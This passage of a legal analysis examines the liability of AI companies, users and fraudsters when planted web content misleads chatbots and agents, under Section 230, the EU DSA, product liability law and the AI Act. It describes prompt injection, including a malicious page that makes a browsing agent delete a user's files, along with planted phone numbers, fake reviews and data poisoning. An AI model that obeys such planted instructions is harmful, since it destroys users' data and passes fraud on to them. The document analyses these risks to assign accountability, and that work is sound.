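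On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar fraud case. Those investors complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Section 230 barred that claim. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, writes that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 protects AI output only when it copies existing material word for word. That reading would leave most AI answers unprotected. But the judge decided only that the *Bouck* investors' allegations were sufficient, and in June he dismissed their case because federal securities law barred the claims.

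No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot or AI summary that repeats planted content. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* still described the law's application to AI tools that summarise or transform content as an issue of first impression. The Delaware ruling in *Starbuck* relied on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, did not raise Section 230 in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. An expert told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of admission that the defence would probably fail. The Character.AI case offers little evidence about planted content, since nobody had planted the chatbot's messages.

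### Applying Section 230 to the test cases

In case 1, the AI company has a strong defence if its tool quotes the forum post and names the forum. Under the usual republication rule, by contrast, naming the source does not help much. If the tool states as a fact that the accountant went to prison, the company can still argue that the whole accusation came from the poster. The accountant's best answer is that the tool omitted the main reason to doubt the accusation, which is that it came from an anonymous stranger. A court could reasonably decide either way.

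Case 2 is the closest to *Marshall's Locksmith*. The fraudster supplied both the phone number and the claim that it belonged to the airline, and the chatbot copied both. The traveller can argue that a map shows many locksmiths, whereas the chatbot picked one number and presented it as the airline's. That difference is probably not enough under *Marshall's Locksmith*, where the search engines also made false information look more reliable than it was. The company's position is much worse if the fraudster's page listed the number without naming the airline and the chatbot added the airline's name itself.

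In case 3, immunity may depend on exactly what the chatbot tells the customer. The Ninth Circuit held in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016) that Yelp was immune for its star ratings, which average users' scores. If a chatbot reports an average of 4.8 stars from fake reviews, its operator could rely on that decision. But telling a customer with diabetes that the patch would suit them goes beyond averaging reviews, because no reviewer knew anything about that customer. The pharmacy would also find it hard to use Section 230 if it sold the patch itself. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the section does not protect a seller from a claim that its product was defective, although Amazon won because it was not the seller.

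The election articles in case 4 would often produce a blended answer, since a chatbot may combine claims from dozens of near-identical pages. Blending weakens the immunity argument, but few people could sue anyway. Section 230 matters more if a state government takes action, because it also overrides conflicting state laws.

### Suing over the design

Claimants sometimes try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its product. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. The traveller in case 2 could similarly blame the developer for building a chatbot that does not check phone numbers.

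One weakness of this argument is that the traveller lost money only because the phone number was false, whereas compulsive use can harm a child whatever the posts contain. In *Joan Doe v. Snap* (2025), a Delaware court disregarded labels such as negligence and product liability and dismissed claims that Snap, Verizon and Apple had failed to keep a sexual predator away from a child. Goldman, in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, quotes the court's reasoning that a claim about a duty to monitor, review or edit content treats the company as a publisher. A duty to check phone numbers on web pages looks much like such a duty.

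In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence, so even a company with a good defence may now have to litigate for longer. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that this will mean long and costly lawsuits for large and small services. The ruling could also give someone harmed by planted content access to the developer's search records.

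### Bills to change Section 230

Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have excluded generative AI from that immunity. Under such a law, a company could not claim immunity on the grounds that its AI tool had faithfully repeated a planted page. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

In December 2025, senators from both parties, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, introduced a bill that would repeal all of Section 230 two years after becoming law. Like any other pending bill, it will lapse if it has not passed by early January 2027. Repeal would also expose the forum in case 1 to liability, and the forum might respond by removing any post that someone complained about. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts have been steadily weakening the section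 without any action by Congress.

Neither change would make AI companies automatically liable. The accountant would still have to prove defamation, and the traveller would still face the rule on pure economic loss.

### The EU's safe harbours

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects three kinds of intermediary service:

- **Mere conduits**, such as internet providers, transmit information without selecting or changing it.
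- **Caching services** store copies temporarily to make transmission more efficient, and must not change them.
- **Hosting services**, such as forums, store information at a user's request. They lose protection if they know that content is illegal and do not act quickly to remove or block it.

The forum in case 1 is a typical host. It is not liable to the accountant for the post until it learns of the accusation, and the DSA bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users write.

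An AI answer fits none of these categories well. The tool selects and changes information, so it is not a conduit or a cache. Hosting is also a poor fit because the poster did not ask the AI company to store anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union has long denied the hosting safe harbour to companies whose active role gives them knowledge or control of the content. Writing the answer looks like such a role, and a German court has already treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. The company could reply that its system works automatically and that no employee knew about the post.

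A company outside the safe harbours is not necessarily liable, because that depends on national law.

### *Russmedia*

In December 2025 the Court of Justice limited the hosting safe harbour further. On a Romanian classified-ads site, an unknown person had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, the site's operator, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

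The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the woman's personal data under the GDPR, partly because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Before publishing an advertisement that contained sensitive data, Russmedia had to check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take precautions against copying. The hosting safe harbour did not excuse it from these duties.

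The facts of *Russmedia* are close to case 1, since an anonymous person posted a damaging falsehood and other sites spread it. The accountant could argue that an AI company that writes about people for profit should also check before it publishes. But the judgment concerned a marketplace and data about a person's sex life. The GDPR protects data about criminal convictions under a separate rule, which the court did not apply. In a 2019 case about Google, the court required search engines to follow the rules on both kinds of data, but only after the person concerned asked for a result to be removed. Courts will have to decide whether an AI tool should follow the marketplace rule or the search engine rule. The marketplace rule seems the better fit when the tool writes the accusation in its own words, because the company can inspect the answer before anyone sees it.

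### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The DSA places extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission named ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large online platform (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until January 2027 to comply. The Commission gave Google Search the same status as ChatGPT in 2023.

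These companies must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, which describes planted content well. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The election articles fit these duties best of the five test cases, because the Commission can act without identifying anyone who lost money.

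The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Most use of ChatGPT doesn't necessarily involve a web search, and it is less clear whether the duties cover answers given without one. The two lawyers argue that they might, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems". Whether they do matters for planted content that a model learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI, which could help show which planted pages reach users.

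OpenAI may argue that a service the Commission has designated as a search engine should get a search engine's legal protection. The designation does not settle this, since the safe harbours depend on what a service does with particular information. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a company's breach of its duties. The traveller in case 2 might try this, but would still have to prove that the breach caused the loss.

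### First Amendment limits

The First Amendment restricts US courts as well as legislators, because an order to pay damages for speech is an act of the state. It is the source of the "actual malice" rule in defamation, and AI companies argue that it also limits claims for negligence and defective products. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned an award against a magazine that had described a dangerous practice, which a 14-year-old died imitating. The court held that the article was protected because it had not incited anyone to try the practice. Courts have also refused to make publishers pay for careless errors in books. If authors and publishers had to guarantee every reader's safety, they would avoid many useful subjects.

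The traveller can reply that a fraudster's phone number is a false statement of fact, not an idea or opinion. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Gertz* that false statements of fact have no constitutional value, though it protected some of them so that people would not be afraid to speak. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices distinguished laws against fraud and defamation, which address specific harm. A negligence claim over a false phone number involves both specific harm and fault, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment defence. In *Weirum*, the radio contest case, the Supreme Court of California rejected the station's First Amendment defence because the claim concerned a danger that the broadcasts had created.

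A claimant may find it easier to defend a claim about defective design than one about content. A court can require an AI agent to request approval before spending money without deciding what anyone may say, and deleting a user's files, as in case 5, is hardly speech. But a claimant cannot turn every complaint about an answer into one about design. A lawsuit is still about content if the jury has to decide which sources a chatbot should have relied on.

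Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the Character.AI suicide case was not persuaded that it does (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*). The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her view. OpenAI is invoking the First Amendment against a widow's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even if a model has no right to speak, its users have a right to receive information, and the developer's choice of sources may be protected in the same way as Google's rankings.

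If an AI company calls an answer its own protected speech, it is harder for the company to claim under Section 230 that someone else provided the information. The decision in *Anderson* depended on this conflict. A company can sometimes use both defences. For example, a newspaper that chooses which readers' comments to display on its website can claim the selection as its own speech, even though the readers wrote the comments. The company behind an AI tool that quotes several forum posts could make the same distinction, but this is much harder when the tool has written the whole answer.

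The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial speech, which probably includes a pharmacy's chatbot recommending a fake product that the pharmacy sells. It gives the most protection in case 4, where the answers concern politics. Even a US law modelled on the DSA's duties could fail on First Amendment grounds. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required large social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as disinformation.

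## Product liability and AI-specific laws

A court examines how the company behaved in a negligence case, and whether the product was safe enough in a product liability case. If a malicious web page makes the agent in case 5 delete files, a developer accused of negligence can point to its security team and months of testing. Under strict product liability, this evidence helps only if it shows that the agent was safe enough.

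Product liability also changes how a court treats the outsider. A developer accused of negligence can blame the loss on a criminal's deliberate act. Under product liability, however, a web-browsing agent that cannot safely open a malicious page may be defective, because any user may eventually come across one, and the attack would then be evidence of the defect.

Companies are still not responsible for every act of sabotage. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after taking Tylenol capsules that an unknown person had laced with cyanide. A federal court in New York held that the packaging was not defective, because it had three tamper-resistant seals and no practical packaging could keep out a determined poisoner.

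### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by including software in its definition of a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

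Courts also consult the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. According to the recitals, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. A free chatbot is covered if a business supplies it commercially. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product is also a manufacturer, so the pharmacy in case 3 could be one.

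The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds an AI model of this kind into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

Chatbots and agents that were on the market by 8 December remain under the older law unless the developer substantially modifies them. An update that lets a chatbot control the user's browser might count as a substantial modification because it changes what the product does and creates new dangers, but a small improvement to the chatbot's answers would not.

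### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the directive matter for planted content:

- **Foreseeable use.** People use web-browsing agents to open pages that neither they nor the developer have checked.
- **Continued learning.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
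- **Cybersecurity.** A security weakness can make a product defective even if it works perfectly when nobody attacks it.
- **Continuing control.** A developer that can still update a product keeps control of it. If attackers find a new method after release, the developer cannot rely on the product having been secure on its first day.
- **Presentation.** Courts consider warnings, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that AI can make mistakes should therefore protect a company less than it did in *Walters*.

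A better product does not by itself prove that an older one was defective. If a rival releases an agent that resists more attacks, the user in case 5 still has to show that the agent they used was less safe than people could expect.

The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, so it is no defence that the company's staff had not read the research. Prompt injection through web pages has been public knowledge since 2023, so this defence is unlikely to succeed in case 5.

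### Which losses count

The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Pure economic loss and damage to reputation are not covered, and neither is a breach of privacy on its own. This rules out many claims over planted content, which mostly causes financial loss or harms reputations. The injured person can still bring other claims under national law, such as negligence or breach of contract.

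Small claims become easier in one respect, because claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### How the directive eases proof

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents to make the evidence understandable. For an AI agent, the evidence could include records of the pages it opened and the actions it took.

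The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that are meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the product is likely to be defective or that the defect is likely to have caused the harm. The recitals mention AI in this context and add that claimants do not have to explain how the system works to show this difficulty.

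The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they still provide much of what Ramakrishnan proposed for plain AI malfunctions in the United States.

### Article 13 and the outsider's act

Under Article 13, the company remains liable for the whole loss when a defect and a third party's act together cause harm. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability, which closely matches case 5.

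This rule applies only once the claimant has established a defect. It stops the developer from reducing its liability because a criminal was also to blame, but the developer can still argue that its agent was as safe as people could expect and that this attack would have beaten any reasonable defence.

The injured person's own fault, however, can reduce or remove the company's liability, for example if a user carelessly ignored a security update that would have blocked the attack. The company may separately seek reimbursement from the person who planted the content.

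### Is an AI answer information or a product?

Under recital 13, software is a product but information is not, and product liability rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. An AI answer is information produced by software, so the recital could be read either to cover it or to exclude it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction under the old directive in *VI v KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical newspaper.

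An AI company will compare its chatbot to the newspaper. The claimant can reply that the newspaper's paper and ink worked properly and a person wrote the bad advice, whereas a chatbot's software chooses the sources and writes the answer. A bad answer may therefore be a sign that the software itself is unsafe.

The claimant has another argument because the directive treats a digital service as part of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. That data is information too, yet the manufacturer can be liable if a defect in the service makes the product dangerous. A search service that supplies web pages to a chatbot looks similar.

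These arguments are strongest when the claimant can identify a failure in how the system works, such as a medical chatbot that cannot tell an advertisement from a clinical source. They are weaker when the chatbot accurately quotes a page and names it. The Court of Justice has not yet decided how the directive applies to AI answers. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court did not apply strict liability because it classified a chatbot as a service.

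### The hijacked agent and the fake helpline

Suppose cases 5 and 2 both happen in an EU country that has adopted the directive, and both systems came onto the market after 8 December 2026.

| Issue | Agent deletes private files | Chatbot gives out a fraudster's number |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The agent is software | The chatbot is software, but the complaint is about information |
| Defect | Likely if a web page can trigger deletion without the user's approval | Possible if the chatbot does not check numbers |
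| Damage | Private data counts | The sham fee is pure economic loss |
| Proof | Deleting files during a price comparison looks like an obvious malfunction | A believable wrong number is harder to call an obvious malfunction |
| Planter's crime | Does not reduce the developer's liability | Makes no difference, because the loss does not count |
| Likely result | The user may well win | The traveller will probably lose |

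The agent's developer will argue that no company can block every hidden instruction. The user can reply that an approval step, like the one OpenAI built into its agent, would have saved the files anyway. The user's claim is weaker if the agent asked for approval and the user approved the deletion without reading the request.

Compensation would cover the cost of recovering family photographs, but the user may have no material loss if a free backup exists. National law determines whether the user can claim for distress over photographs that are permanently lost.

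The directive also protects data less than physical property. It covers damage to a laptop used for both work and private purposes, but not the loss of files used for both, because the recitals exclude data used even partly for work. A self-employed person could therefore recover nothing for a lost digital address book that lists both friends and clients.

If the agent orders the unwanted subscription instead, the user has probably lost only money, and the directive does not cover that loss even if the agent's weakness and the attack are identical. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. The directive's ban on contract terms that limit a company's liability under it does not help with losses the directive doesn't cover. The user may have other remedies.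 EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, although this is of little use against a fraudster who ignores the cancellation.

The traveller in case 2 has the same problem. Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is defective when it gives out unchecked phone numbers, the traveller would still have to rely on negligence, contract or consumer law.

### The other test cases under the directive

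In case 1, the accountant cannot use the directive to claim for a damaged reputation or lost clients. If the accountant developed a medically recognised depressive illness, they could argue that it was a personal injury. The court would still have to find that the AI's answer caused the illness and treat the answer as more than information.

In Case 3, the customer has a better chance if they fall ill after trusting the patch's readings, because illness is a personal injury. If they sued over the chatbot's recommendation, a court would have to decide whether an AI answer counts as information. A claim over the patch itself is simpler, because the patch is an ordinary physical product that does not do what its makers promised.

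If the maker is outside the EU, the customer can sue the company that imported the patch. If the pharmacy sold the patch and the customer cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask the pharmacy to name one or to name its own supplier. The pharmacy becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule can apply if the pharmacy runs an online marketplace and leads an average shopper to believe that the patch comes from the pharmacy or a seller under its control. An enthusiastic recommendation from the pharmacy's own chatbot could help create that belief.

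The directive offers nothing to the people misled in case 4, unless some of them suffered a listed kind of damage.

### Which countries have adopted it

Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by the summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany followed in October. Another eleven countries had drafts when Reed Smith counted, including the Netherlands and Slovakia, which were close to finishing. The law firm found no public progress in five countries, including Greece and Spain.

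Some countries will be late. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

A delay matters because people generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. An Austrian whose agent deletes private files on 10 December would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. They might also be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for implementing the directive late.

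National laws may also differ, although the directive leaves little room for this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts removed the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof. If those drafts become law, the user in case 5 might win more easily in Finland than in Germany. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not mention software.

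### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the new product rules. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. It would also have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. For systems that were not high-risk, such as most chatbots, this second presumption would have applied only when the link was excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

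If the traveller in case 2 had shown that the developer carelessly failed to check phone numbers, the proposal could have helped the traveller prove that a check would have stopped this number. Unlike the product directive, it would have covered financial loss and damage to reputation, but only where national law already protected people against them. It would not have created a new duty to prevent financial loss, so the traveller could still have lost the case in Germany.

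Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews one of them, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about new rules. A Green member quoted there compares harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The comparison overstates the need for new rules on physical harm, which the product directive already covers. The larger gap is for people who lose money or reputation, as in cases 1 and 2.

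### Security duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and supply AI systems. Two of its articles could apply to planted content.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must address data poisoning (the manipulation of training data) and inputs designed to make a model err. The article could therefore cover both content planted for training and pages planted for retrieval. But high-risk systems are those used for purposes such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, along with certain AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot that gives out an airline's phone number is not high-risk.

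**Article 55** applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most powerful ones. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's recitals connect the security duty mainly with theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Someone who posts a false forum comment has not broken into anything, so the duties to test the model and reduce risks fit planted content better than the security duty does.

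EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone Article 15 of the AI Act, which was due to apply from August. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

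Victims receive none of that money, and the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. A breach may still help them in a claim under another law. Under the product directive, for example, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a relevant safety rule. If an AI medical device gave a patient a dangerous dose because its maker had not protected it against poisoned data, the patient could rely on the breach of Article 15 to establish a defect, once that article applies to such devices. Article 55 is less certain to help the user in case 5, because the company could argue that the article protects society against large-scale risks rather than one person's files.

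Another possibility is section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, under which someone who breaks a law that protects particular people can owe them damages, even for pure economic loss. Courts have yet to decide which duties in the AI Act qualify. If Article 15 qualified, it could help people who lose money because of high-risk systems, but not the traveller in case 2.

### Mushrooms and chatbots in US courts

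US product liability law varies by state, and courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when they picked and ate wild mushrooms. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it.

The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the mushroom guide was not a product. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the guide's accuracy. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software might count as a product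 if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

A federal court in Florida took up this distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The judge let product liability claims continue to the extent that they concerned defects in the Character.AI app and not the ideas or expressions in it. The teenager's mother alleged, among other defects, that the app failed to check users' ages and had no way to exclude indecent content. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component, which could matter when one company builds a chatbot on another's model.

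*Garcia* does not overrule *Winter*, and the two rulings can be reconciled. *Winter* protects the publisher of a book's content, while *Garcia* lets a claimant challenge the design of an app that delivers content. *Garcia* also has limited authority because it is an early trial court ruling.

The hijacked agent fits the *Garcia* approach well, because the user can complain that it deletes files without approval, which does not involve any idea or opinion. The traveller in case 2 would have to describe the false phone number as a design problem, and the developer would reply that the complaint is about content. US product liability law also generally excludes pure economic loss, so the traveller would probably lose even if the court accepted the chatbot as a product. This rule may also be a problem for the agent's user if the court does not treat the deleted files as property.

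The customer who falls ill in case 3 has a physical injury, but *Winter* is a more direct obstacle to their claim because a recommendation resembles advice in a book. The customer could argue that the chatbot is closer to a chart, since the pharmacy offers it as a tool for choosing particular products. They could also argue that a safe design would check whether a medical device has official approval before recommending it.

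Product liability differs less from negligence in the United States than in the EU. In many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A jury then compares the risks and costs of the two designs, much as it would compare precautions in a negligence case.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that remove users' rights.

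Its definition of harm is broader than the EU directive's because it includes financial and reputational injury. The traveller in case 2 could therefore claim for the sham fee, and the accountant in case 1 could at least argue that an AI tool was defective because it repeated anonymous accusations. Both would still have to prove a defect and overcome defences based on free speech and Section 230.

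The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber of Congress, and it faces the same January 2027 deadline as the bill to repeal Section 230.

### State laws against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. In case 5, the developer could not escape liability by arguing that the agent deleted the files on its own.

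The law does not create strict liability or a new right to sue. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that other people were at fault. The developer's main argument is likely to be that the person who planted the instructions is to blame.

Under a narrower Utah rule, in effect since May 2024, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement, so the pharmacy in case 3 could not blame its chatbot for a deceptive recommendation. But Utah's main law on deceptive sales requires the seller to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so the pharmacy could still win if the fake reviews had fooled it too.

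## How the loss is divided among the wrongdoer, the companies and the user

Several people can be at fault for the same loss. In case 2, the fraudster planted the phone number, the AI company may have been careless in giving it out, and the traveller may have been careless in trusting it. Claimants often cannot find the planter or collect any money from them, so someone else has to bear the planter's share. Who that is depends on four rules:

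- Comparative fault: a court gives each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the claimant's compensation by the claimant's own percentage.
- Several-only liability: each defendant pays only its own percentage.
- Joint and several liability: the claimant can collect the full compensation from any one defendant.
- Contribution: a defendant who has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others.

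Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, quotes a Pennsylvania lawyer who compared joint liability to five boys throwing rocks, one of which breaks a neighbour's window. Any mother, the lawyer said, would send her son to buy new glass and tell him to talk to the other four about the cost. The comparison suits a group of people who all posted the same lie better than it suits an AI company that failed to notice the lie.

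### A $10,000 loss

Suppose a user loses $10,000 through a fake helpline, and nobody can find the person who planted it. A court finds that person 70% at fault, the AI company 20% and the user 10%. Assume also that the user has overcome the rule on pure economic loss, which would block many such claims.

The user's 10% share reduces the possible compensation to $9,000. Under several-only liability, the AI company pays 20% of the loss, or $2,000. The user bears the other $8,000, of which $7,000 is the planter's share. Under joint and several liability, the AI company pays the full $9,000. It can then claim $7,000 from the planter, but that right is worthless unless the planter can be found and is able to pay.

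| Rule | AI company pays | User bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Joint and several | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| Reallocation | $6,667 | $3,333 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $10,000 |

Some US states use a compromise called reallocation, which divides a share that nobody can collect between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The AI company would then take on two-thirds of the planter's $7,000 share and the user one-third. Contributory negligence is much harsher on the user. In the few states that keep it, including Maryland and Virginia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated 2026).

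Some states mix the rules. In injury cases, California keeps joint liability for economic losses but limits each defendant to its own share of non-economic losses, according to the law firm White and Williams. If the pharmacy in case 3 were partly at fault, the customer who fell ill could collect all their medical bills from it, but only the pharmacy's share of the compensation for pain.

The division of loss also depends on whether a jury can assign fault to someone who is not in court. Bublick cites an Arizona case that compared a bar's carelessness with the fault of an unidentified attacker. An AI company could use such a rule to blame the anonymous person who planted the content.

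In Australia, defendants are liable only for their own share of the loss in many claims over financial loss and property damage, but not in claims for personal injury. In *Hunt & Hunt Lawyers v Mitchell Morgan Nominees Pty Ltd* (2013), a man forged his business partner's signature to borrow about A$1 million against the partner's property, with help from a cousin who was a solicitor. The lender's law firm had drafted the mortgage so badly that the lender could not recover its money from the property. By the time of the trial, both fraudsters were bankrupt.

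The High Court of Australia upheld the trial judge's decision that the law firm owed only 12.5% of the loss, or about A$125,000 before interest. The court explained that joint liability puts the risk of an insolvent wrongdoer on the other defendants, while proportionate liability moves it to the victim. Australia adopted proportionate liability in response to fears that liability insurance would become unobtainable. An official inquiry had noted that victims often sued only the insured professionals, even when others were also to blame. AI companies could also complain that victims single them out.

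### Paying for a crime one should have guarded against

Section 14 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on apportionment makes an exception to several-only liability. Someone who is liable for failing to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. In the example, the AI company would owe 20% plus 70%, or $9,000, even in a state that otherwise limits defendants to their own shares.

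The Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) shows how much the exception can matter. A former maintenance man robbed and murdered James Santelli in a motel room. The motel's owner had given the man a master key without asking about his criminal record, and didn't take it back when the man walked off the job. A jury set the damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli. The owner therefore owed $41,400, whereas under section 14 he would have owed about $2.05 million.

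Indiana's Court of Appeals adopted section 14, reasoning that it would help compensate victims adequately, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary (2012). The state's Supreme Court then rejected it because Indiana's legislature had told juries to count deliberate wrongdoing when they divide fault. The legislature had also abolished contribution, so the owner could not have recovered the murderer's share from him. But the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial on the percentages of fault, and said a jury may sometimes blame a careless landowner more than the criminal. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by pointing to a crime they should have guarded against.

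Critics of section 14 object that it makes a minor party pay for someone else's crime. An AI company that is 20% at fault pays 90% of the loss, and a small deployer could go bankrupt over a fraud it gained nothing from. One scholar cited by Bublick thinks that holding a careless defendant fully liable deters too much.

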